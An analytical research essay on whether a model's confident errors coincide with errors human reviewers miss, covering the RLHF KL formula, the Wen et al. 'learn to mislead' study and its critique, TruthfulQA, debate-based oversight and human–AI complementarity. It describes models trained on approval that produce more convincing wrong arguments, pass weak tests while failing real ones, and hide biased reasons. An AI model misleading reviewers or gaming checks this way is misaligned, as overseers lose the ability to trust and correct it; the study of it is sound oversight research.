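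A confidence signal is also an answer to the question of whether an output is correct. A direct translator would have low confidence that the failed CUDA installation had worked, while a human simulator would be as confident as someone reading a clean log. If confidence worked like the human simulator, the errors the model failed to flag would be nearly the same as the errors reviewers missed.

This extends the argument beyond what Christiano and colleagues claimed. They looked for any plausible way a training method could fail and didn't estimate how likely the failure was. Most of their discussion also assumes both the model and the person reason with a simple kind of probabilistic network, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

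Sampling several answers wouldn't necessarily reveal the errors reviewers miss. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the diamond problem, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that picks at random among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers vary, but the variation reflects the person's uncertainty. A language model that picked this way for each sample would give inconsistent answers where people are unsure, but would repeat the same error where people are confidently wrong.

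### How ratings can change confidence

The human simulator is hypothetical, but there is a simpler way for ratings to get into a confidence signal. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. With the common form of this penalty, the ideal result of training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

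where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. An answer's probability after training therefore depends on how likely the original model was to give it and on how much the reward model likes it.

Suppose that before training on human approval, a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. If raters find the wrong answer more convincing, and the difference in reward multiplies its odds by ten, its probability rises to 87%. A rule that sends answers with a probability below 80% to a reviewer would have flagged the wrong answer before training, but not after. Ten sampled answers would have been roughly split before training, but about nine would be wrong afterwards. If raters instead recognise the right answer and the reward favours it just as strongly, its probability rises from 60% to 94%. The model's confidence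 therefore becomes a better guide to correctness where raters are competent and a worse one where they are not, which would make the errors it fails to flag overlap with those reviewers miss. Real training only approximates this formula, and longer outputs are more complicated than a choice between two answers.

Approval training can affect some error signals more than others. Ratings affect stated confidence directly if raters prefer answers that sound sure. A model's judgment of its own answer could turn into a prediction of what a rater would think, as with the human simulator. If researchers fit a probe to ground-truth labels after approval training, there is no particular reason to expect it to track approval, though it can only use information still in the activations. If they fit it to reviewers' verdicts instead, it learns the reviewers' mistakes too.

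Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature adjustment largely repaired their RLHF models' calibration on several tests, which is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim. The adjustment doesn't change which answer comes first, so its success suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the models' confidence on those tests rather than shifted it towards persuasive wrong answers. But calibration is an average over many questions, and it could look fine even if confidence were badly wrong on the few questions where raters are easy to fool.

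### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people get worse at spotting a model's errors after the model is trained on human approval. In the first of two tasks, taken from the QuALITY dataset, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit determined the correct option. In the second task, taken from the APPS benchmark, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34 per problem.

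Wen and colleagues used two small models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They first trained each model to imitate good examples and then applied reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried two reward models. The "task-specific" one was trained to imitate human judgments of answers and arguments of this kind. The "general" one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the outputs of two models.

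They didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for the programs. Instead, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and only 0.49 for the full test suite.

People then judged the outputs without knowing which version of the model had written them. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how the results changed with training.

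| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of human judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Reviewer false positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, people's judgments after training were worse than a coin flip.

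Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so filtering can't explain the increase. Because the question task had only one wrong option, both versions of the model had argued for the same wrong answer. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more believable.

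The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions with both versions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

The programs also show how training made errors harder for evaluators to catch. In the cases Wen and colleagues describe, wrong programs from before training usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Wrong programs from after training could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and still looked worse to the evaluator. The later programs also had more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions,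 so their logic was harder to follow and evaluators relied more on their own simple tests.

In a further experiment on 160 of the items, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness. The models got more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. So how much reinforcement learning misleads people depends on the reward. The comparison is harder to interpret for the questions, because this reward didn't improve the models' arguments. People often found them unconvincing and answered "unsure", which the study counted as not approving.

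### A critique and a partial rerun

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the question-answering task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded right. The model in training saw a passage cut to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that about 86 to 88% of these shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original setup, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, it could learn little besides how to persuade.

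They then fixed these problems for the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly from about 52%. When they kept the newer model but again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the model in training, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement.

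Wen and colleagues responded in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that many developers shorten inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read long documents. They still think their experiment shows unintended deception. The comparison to rushed raters is reasonable up to a point, since it makes the question task an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' theory, with raters who see almost none of the evidence. But the original paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF and didn't mention that the passage was missing. Readers can't take its figures for the question task as typical of approval training.

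Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their rerun doesn't show whether people would catch the remaining errors. Wen and colleagues found that people missed 46.7% of errors before training. At that rate, people would miss roughly 24 of the 51 errors in every 100 answers. The corrected training leaves only 28 errors, so people would miss about 20 even if the miss rate rose to 70.2%. The corrected experiment could therefore be a case of filtering, with a higher miss rate but fewer missed errors. The number of missed errors would grow only if the miss rate exceeded about 85%.

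The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun that experiment. They measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%. If the false positive rates hold for all wrong programs, people would have missed about 19 wrong programs in every 100 before training and 31 after it, which suggests that training made the wrong programs more persuasive.

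### What the experiment leaves open

Ten minutes isn't long to check an algorithm, and a company that reviews only a few outputs can allow more time. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the skill of their evaluators, so we don't know how quickly the effect would shrink with more of either. Short limits are realistic for the people who produce training data, who often spend only a minute or so on a rating. But the argument holds only if later reviewers resemble those raters. An engineer with an afternoon and a proper test suite may catch the errors in a program from a model that learned to pass three simple tests.

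The models were also small and are now old. Larger models can solve many of these problems outright, so they make fewer errors, but they may also be better at making an error look right. The choice of model and prompt matters too. When Chandna and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with a prompt that let it reason, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even without the passages.

No person rated anything during training in the programming experiment, so it wasn't really approval training. The two easy tests also only roughly imitate human judgment, with a correlation of 0.59. But people did evaluate the results, and they were fooled by the kind of errors their own checks didn't cover. If anything, the lack of human ratings makes the result more general, because any check with the same gaps could have the same effect.

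Wen and colleagues never measured the model's confidence, which is the biggest gap for our question. They did measure the evaluators' confidence, and found that more evaluators were certain of wrong answers after the model was trained on human approval. This supports the claim that the errors remaining after training are convincing, but it doesn't test whether the model would have flagged them. If the model left 40 of 100 errors unflagged and reviewers' misses rose from 41 to 65, the model and reviewers could still have missed anywhere from 5 to 40 of the same errors.

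Wen and colleagues tested one possible confidence signal, a probe trained to detect wrong programs from the model's activations. A similar probe had achieved an AUROC of 99.3% at detecting the bad behaviour of a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the model after RLHF, Wen and colleagues' probe did no better than chance. A company that used this probe to decide what to review would have missed many of the errors that people missed. But a probe that performs at chance misses errors at random, so this isn't evidence that it misses the *same* errors as people. The comparison with the sleeper agent also doesn't show that RLHF caused the failure, because the probe might have done just as badly on the same model before RLHF.

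Researchers could test the claim directly by repeating the programming experiment and recording several confidence signals for each program before and after training. If approval training creates overlap, confidence should rise more on the wrong programs that evaluators accept than on the wrong programs they reject. If it only makes the model overconfident, confidence should rise about equally on both.

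### Rewards that a program can check

Developers now train many models for mathematics and programming with automatic rewards, for example by checking an answer against a key or running a test suite. They still use human preferences, or reward models that imitate them, for tasks such as writing and advice, where no such check exists. They rarely publish how much they use each method, so it's hard to say how much of a current model's behaviour comes from training on human approval.

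An automatic reward is independent of human approval only if it can catch errors that people miss. Both rewards in the programming experiment were automatic. Rewarding the model for passing two easy tests produced programs that fooled people, while rewarding it for passing the full suite produced more correct programs and a much smaller rise in the false positive rate. If no test in the suite covers 29 February, a model can earn full marks with the faulty subscription function, and a reviewer who relies on the same suite will approve it.

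## The case that models and people share misconceptions

A model and its reviewers could miss the same errors even if nobody had rated the model's outputs. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and some of it repeats popular false beliefs, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. A model may repeat this claim confidently, and a reviewer who believes it will approve. Coding habits could spread in the same way. If most programmers move a date forward a year by adding one to the year, which fails for February 29, a model that learned from their code will probably do the same, and the programmers who review its code won't find anything odd.

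### Imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguished two reasons a model might give a false answer. One is that it hasn't learned a task well enough. Asked to multiply 1241 by 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812, although the product is 152,643. The other is that people often write the false answer, so a model that predicts human text well will tend to write it too. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training data. They expected larger models to make fewer mistakes like the multiplication error but produce more imitative falsehoods.

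Lin and colleagues tested whether models repeat human misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of them, and a person was truthful on 94%. Larger models generally did worse, and in one family the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions doesn't explain the result.

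For about half the questions, Lin and colleagues tested drafts on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, so the 58% doesn't measure how often GPT-3 repeated myths in ordinary use. The 94% came from one person who answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. It suggests that a reviewer who looks things up would catch most imitative falsehoods. The benchmark therefore shows that models repeated misconceptions that some people hold, but not that reviewers would accept them.

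TruthfulQA is also a poor guide to current models. Its creators have since revised it, and *DISCO* (2025) describes a 791-question version that drops outdated questions and asks the model to choose between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence of contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data. Models can also identify correct answers on truthfulness benchmarks from superficial features of the text, a problem that *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to fix. A high score could therefore mean either that a model no longer repeats myths or that it has learned the test.

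### A hard integral and a popular myth

Suppose a model gets a difficult integral wrong. If we sample ten answers, they will probably differ, because the model can go wrong at many steps. Its confidence is low, so the system sends the answer to a reviewer. The reviewer may also find the integral difficult and approve the wrong answer. The reviewer has then missed the error, but the model flagged it, so it isn't a shared miss.

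Repeating the claim that we use only 10% of our brains takes no working out, so a model may give the same answer all ten times it is asked. A reviewer who believes the claim won't hesitate to accept it.

| Error | Model's confidence | Reviewer's likely reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a hard integral | Low | Unsure, may approve it | Flagged, possibly missed |
| Popular myth | High | Approves it | Shared miss |
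| False fact that only this model has learned | High | Rejects it after checking | Unflagged, but catchable |

This is consistent with the earlier example in which a model left most "hard" errors unflagged, because those errors were hard to *notice*, whereas an integral is hard to *solve*. Models are usually less confident on problems that are hard to solve. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker fits this pattern, since people were also less accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low. An error is hard to notice when the answer looks complete and gives no reason to recheck it. The leap-day bug is one example, and another is the mistake made by Knight and Leveson's four students who compared cosines instead of angles.

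Even a popular myth won't always produce high confidence. Suppose 70% of the texts that answer some question repeat a myth and 30% correct it, and a model has learned exactly these proportions. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability $p$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the myth's probability becomes

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.84,$$

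and the chance that 15 samples all repeat it is only about 8%. If 95% of the texts repeat the myth, that chance is about 96%. Sample inconsistency should therefore expose myths that people often dispute in writing, and fail on those that almost nobody disputes. This is awkward for researchers, because they take their test questions from lists of well-known myths, and a myth gets onto such a list only after someone has debunked it.

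### Myths in newer models

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 false statements from a book on popular psychology. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each labeled 8% of them true, Llama 3.3 labeled 22% true, and GPT-4o 24%. Psychology students believed 51% of the same statements in one set of results and 63% in another.

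This is good evidence against the simplest version of the case, in which models repeat whatever most people believe. Gemini endorsed only four of the 50 myths, so even a reviewer who believed all 50 would have shared just four errors with it. But that reviewer might still have missed every error Gemini made. The averages also don't show whether the models endorsed the myths that most people believe. The test was easy in one respect, because every statement was false and a model that answered "false" to everything would have scored perfectly. Koopman and Zuccon also didn't measure how confident the models were.

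Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, reported the opposite result for autism. They compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models from May 2025 with 178 people in Spain on 28 statements, and reported error rates of 44.8% for the models and 36.2% for the people. This comparison deserves little weight because the people were unusually well educated, and the paper's results for individual statements imply a human error rate of about 24% rather than the reported 36.2%. Still, the models did better on claims that scientists have explicitly debunked, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, and worse on claims about autistic people's social and emotional lives. We would expect this pattern if models stop repeating a myth when enough people write against it.

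A misconception can also reach the model through the question. When Koopman and Zuccon put "I truly believe" before a myth, the models endorsed it more often. In another test, they had a model write a passage defending each myth and included the passage in the prompt. Gemini's endorsement rate rose from 8% to 51%, while Llama 4's was only 4%. A person who believes a myth may therefore get and accept an answer that agrees with it. The two errors then coincide because the person's error caused the model's, even if the model would have answered a neutral question correctly.

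Even when a model disagrees with a user, the user may keep the misconception. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false assertions in five languages and found that models tend to correct people indirectly and mix the correction with agreement. In a study of 300 people, this ambiguity sometimes left misconceptions in place. A reviewer could read such a reply as confirming what they already thought.

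### Systematic human error

If reviewers make random mistakes, a company can catch more errors by adding reviewers. If each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of missing a particular error, a majority of five will miss it only about 16% of the time. But if all five believe the same myth, their vote is no better than one person's opinion.

Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Debates break a large question into smaller ones that the person can answer, so the person's systematic errors on the smaller questions can make the final verdict wrong.

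Irving's proposal starts from the assumption that people are wrong on only a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, though we don't know which ones. If $H(x)$ is the human answer to question $x$, and $\mu$ describes how often each question comes up, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[H(x)\text{ is wrong}\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

He then lets the debater who attacks a claim overwrite the human answers to any share $\varepsilon$ of questions. In theory, the other debater can win only with an argument that doesn't depend on the overwritten answers. A claim that rests entirely on one popular myth would fail, because the attacker could overwrite the answer that reflects the myth.

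The weak point is $\mu$. People may be wrong on 2% of the questions they normally encounter, but skilled debaters could steer them towards that 2%. Irving therefore warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make a debate safe. Confidence-triggered review has a similar problem. Reviewers who do well on a random sample of outputs may still do badly on a model's confident errors, because these are a selected group.

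A commenter asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when there are no correct answers to compare people with. One reply was to give a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. This works only if the team doesn't share the ordinary reviewers' misconception. In another comment, Irving gave people's optimism about new AI safety schemes as an example. Many organisations plan to have AI do safety research under human oversight, and the people judging a scheme may want to believe it works. A model trained on safety researchers' writing could pick up the same optimism.

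Whole fields of experts can share an error. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. A model trained only on the physics of 1880 would presumably have said that the aether exists, and the best reviewers of the time would have agreed. Physicists eventually gave up the idea after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues worry that safety researchers might deploy a dangerous system before they discover an error of this kind.

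But they also argue that AI systems will make "alien mistakes" that people wouldn't. In their example, an AI doing research writes a test for hidden scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might miss this because they wouldn't think to check the file name. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable problem in loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. When this changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. Someone who reviewed a single application and the model's reasoning would usually see nothing wrong. So people can miss a model's errors without sharing its misconceptions.

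Reviewers can also catch errors by knowing things the model doesn't. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods help people check AI. It concluded that the people's extra knowledge probably contributed to the good results, and that this advantage shrinks as models improve. As it shrinks, a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones that reviewers can't correct either.

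### Errors that survive repeated sampling

If models confidently repeat misconceptions, some of their errors should stay the same however often we sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in answers to science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). They took the model's most likely answer to each question and, if it was wrong, drew another 15 answers at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

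They did this for nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 100 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 30 and 50, the self-consistent share rises from a third to almost two thirds. A rule that relies on sample inconsistency would then miss a larger share of the larger model's errors, even though that model is more accurate.

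Lin and colleagues' theory predicts something like this, but another possible explanation is that larger models vary their answers less, so some errors that would be inconsistent in a small model become self-consistent in a large one. Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause could be common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they don't settle the question.

They also tested how well several confidence signals separate each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

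| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The sharp drop in semantic entropy's AUROC on self-consistent errors follows largely from how Tan and colleagues sorted the errors. If every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. A self-consistent error can therefore at best tie with a correct answer, so the AUROC can't be much above 0.5. The sorting also inflates the 0.88, which covers only errors on which the samples disagreed. If 30% of all errors were self-consistent, the AUROC over both types would be about 0.75.

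The other signals are more informative, because Tan and colleagues didn't use them to sort the errors. All of them did worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors really are harder to detect. But the probes still did much better than chance, so the model's activations often contain some sign of the error even when its answers don't. Using a second model's activations improved detection further.

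The same paper has the best evidence against popular myths as the main cause. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Both models learned from large amounts of human text, so a widespread myth should often mislead both. The low overlap fits better with false facts that one model has learned and another hasn't.

The comparison isn't decisive. Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large as the other model and may have learned the right answer to some questions where the smaller one repeated a real misconception. The test was also strict, since one different answer among 15 ruled out a match. Two models that erred independently would rarely give the same wrong answer to an open question, so even 9.6% suggests that some errors have a common source.

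Reviewers may also miss an error that people don't share with the model. Someone who has never heard of the subject may approve a false answer because it sounds reasonable. But that person would probably approve many of the model's inconsistent errors too, and the model's misses overlap with the reviewers' only if people are worse at catching self-consistent errors than inconsistent ones.

Tan and colleagues had no people review the answers, so they didn't test this. A direct test would mix a model's correct answers with its self-consistent and inconsistent errors on similar subjects, and ask people to judge each answer, first from memory and then with a search engine. If popular misconceptions cause most self-consistent errors, people should accept more of them than of the inconsistent errors, especially from memory. If the main cause is faults that people don't share, they should accept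 both types at similar rates.

### Confident errors in deployed models

Pandey and colleagues' audit of Apple's on-device model found that some signals detect the model's errors much better than others. The model's stated confidence averaged almost 99% and was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that used only surface features of the confident answers did hardly better, with an AUROC of 0.55, though no human reviewers took part. Pandey and colleagues then had the model answer each question five times. Agreement among the five answers reached an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematical word problems.

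Many errors that the model stated with near certainty therefore changed when it answered again, as we would expect from guesses rather than well-established myths. Questions with a false premise, such as those about something that doesn't exist, fit the same pattern. In the main test, the model went along with the premise and answered confidently 69% of the time. When Pandey and colleagues used agreement among five samples to decide whether to withhold an answer, the rate of confidently invented answers to such questions fell from 75% to 3%. A user who believed the premise might well have accepted the invented answer, but disagreement among the samples exposed it. However, the same method also withheld about 72% of answers to ordinary factual questions.

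How often models make confident errors also varies enormously. In the audit's factual questions, 67.9% of all the Apple model's answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. Llama 3.2 3B, a model of similar size, did this on 35.7%. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used the same 80% cutoff in November 2026 to test much stronger models on a narrow task, naming the person who wrote a text from the text alone. Their results were:

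| Model | Share of answers that were wrong with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.1% |

The highest rate here is 17 times the lowest. A model that makes very few confident errors can't produce many shared misses, even if its misconceptions closely resemble people's. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 named the right person only 27% of the time. If the 0.3% applies to those texts, flagging every answer below 80% confidence would miss only about one in 240 of its errors. But Fable 5.2 gave about three quarters of its answers a confidence below 25%, so this rule would send at least that share to a reviewer.

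The low rates are probably due partly to the task. A model has good reason to be uncertain about who wrote an anonymous comment, and there is no popular myth about the author that it could have learned. The same model might have much less reason to be uncertain when almost everyone who writes about a question gets it wrong.

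## The case that models and people fail on different items

A model and a person usually make errors for different reasons. The model can search a long document for one detail without getting tired, and its training data contains more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The person reads slowly, but can look things up and has years of ordinary experience. A reviewer born on 29 February would probably notice the bug in the subscription function at once, regardless of the model's confidence. If most errors come from differences like these, people will catch many of the model's errors, and together they will be more accurate than either alone.

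Three recent studies asked people and models the same questions, so they give fairly direct evidence on whether both get the same ones wrong. It takes more arithmetic to work out whether people miss the particular errors that a model fails to flag, and the answer is different.

### When a combination beats both

Suppose a system uses a person's answer when the model's confidence is low and the model's answer otherwise. Let $q$ be the share of questions with low confidence. Let $P_F$ and $M_F$ be the accuracy of the person and the model on these flagged questions, and $P_U$ and $M_U$ their accuracy on the unflagged ones. Compared with the model alone, the system gains

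$$q\,(P_F-M_F),$$

and compared with the person alone it gains

$$(1-q)\,(M_U-P_U).$$

The combination therefore beats both if the person is more accurate on flagged questions and the model is more accurate on unflagged ones. This can't happen if both are wrong on exactly the same flagged questions, because then $P_F=M_F$. According to Jain and colleagues, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2022) showed that less correlated errors allow such systems to outperform both members.

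Neither formula depends on how many of the model's unflagged errors the person would catch, so a system can achieve complementarity even if the person would miss all of them.

### A success in fact-checking

In the fact-checking study described earlier, Jain and colleagues found that a model and human raters complemented each other. They trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web for each, quote the evidence and give a verdict. They measured the model's confidence by the agreement among its sampled verdicts. When confidence was 0.62 or lower, they used the majority vote of human raters instead of the model's verdict.

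The combination was 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for people's majority vote. The improvement over the model came entirely from the low-confidence sentences. The counts in this table were calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Confidence 0.62 or lower | Confidence above 0.62 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 280 | 1,638 | 1,918 |
| Model wrong | 111 | 125 | 236 |
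| People's majority wrong | 80 | 292 | 372 |

They chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which slightly inflates the result. But a range of thresholds worked, and 0.62 worked again in a later round with more practised raters, where the combination reached 90.3% accuracy.

The number still missing is how many of the 125 confident errors people also got wrong. Jain and colleagues report people's accuracy on the model's errors only for low-confidence sentences, and the totals can't fill the gap. Suppose people were also wrong on $k$ of the 125. If they took over all the confident sentences, they would fix $125-k$ errors and introduce $292-k$ new ones. The net loss is 167 whatever $k$ is, so the combined accuracy of 89.3% is equally consistent with people catching all 125 errors or none. (An appendix gives the accuracy of the majority vote as 84.7%, not 80.6%.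 That would lower the 292 to about 213, but $k$ would still cancel out.)

The low-confidence figures suggest that human and model errors are only weakly related. In a follow-up experiment, individual raters without AI help were right on 61.5% of the sentences the model got wrong and 71.3% of those it got right. They therefore missed 38.5% of the model's errors, compared with their overall error rate of about 33%. The correlation between their errors and the model's was only about 0.10. At those rates, a typical rater would fix 68 of the model's 111 errors and introduce 49 new ones.

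If the relationship were equally weak above the threshold, people would miss roughly 31 of the 125 confident errors, compared with 22 under independence. The figure of 31 is a guess, and it may be too low, because the arguments about approval training and shared misconceptions concern confident errors in particular.

People also share fewer errors with the model when they try harder. When Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate, their accuracy on the model's low-confidence errors rose from about 61% to 67%.

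### Showing people the model's answer

The raters in these comparisons hadn't seen the model's verdict, whereas a reviewer normally has the model's output on the screen. Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of showing people parts of the model's work on the low-confidence sentences. When people saw the model's evidence, reasoning and verdicts, they were right on 86% of the sentences it got right. On the sentences it got wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, and the paper's averages imply a drop from 61.5% to about 45%. Seeing the model's work therefore raised the share of its errors that people also made from 38.5% to about 55%.

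The way the team selected reasoning to show raters may even have made the wrong verdicts slightly more convincing. They had trained a reward model on people's preferences between fact-checks, to predict which ones people would like. From the samples that agreed with the majority verdict, they showed raters the one with the highest reward score. Without a comparison to reasoning picked at random, we can't tell whether this had an effect.

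People did better when they saw only search results and word-for-word quotes from web pages. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right and didn't lower it where the model was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). With this help, people's majority vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

Practice may explain some of that result, because the experiment was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round, raters working alone were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the quotes no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the model's confidence, lowered their accuracy on low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A reviewer who can already find the evidence seems to gain little from the model's output and may adopt its errors.

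### Nine sets of questions

Fact-checking suits human reviewers because anyone with a search engine can do it. To test whether the result holds for other tasks, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The questions included reading comprehension, web research, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone.

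Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answer each question 20 times and took its most common answer. To measure its confidence, they averaged the percentages it stated when giving that answer and recalibrated the result. They also had 420 people from an online pool answer the questions without seeing the model's answers. They left out one source of questions because the model scored 98.3% on it, used part of the remaining data to choose thresholds, and tested the system on 952 questions.

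The model was right on 68.9% of these questions, and people's majority vote was right on 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, which is about four more questions than the model alone. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the gain is no real evidence of complementarity.

The model got 296 questions wrong. People got 85 of these right (8.9% of all questions) and 211 wrong, so they failed on 71% of the model's errors, compared with 50% of all questions. Much of this gap comes from pooling easy tasks, such as web research, with hard ones, such as graduate science, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people and models fail on the same items. This is the covariance in difficulty described earlier, but across tasks rather than inputs.

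The next table uses the paper's accuracy figures for each source to work out the counts.

| Source | Questions | Model's errors | People also wrong on those errors | People wrong on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web research) | 180 | 24 | 13 (54%) | 31% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 180 | 35 | 19 (54%) | 39% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 232 | 89 | 73 (82%) | 70% |
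| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 88 | 28 | 19 (68%) | 56% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 88 | 71 | 66 (93%) | 88% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 11 | 4 (36%) | 17% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 64 | 27 | 13 (48%) | 58% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 11 | 4 (36%) | 27% |
| **All** | 952 | 296 | 211 (71%) | 50% |

If errors were independent across the whole set, people would have been wrong on about 148 of the model's 296 errors. If they were independent only within each source, the figure would be about 182, or 61%. Pooling the sources therefore explains a little over half of the difference between 148 and the actual count of 211. The remaining 29 shared errors amount to nearly five standard deviations, which is too many to attribute to chance. Pooling also raises the correlation from about 0.16 within sources to 0.28 overall.

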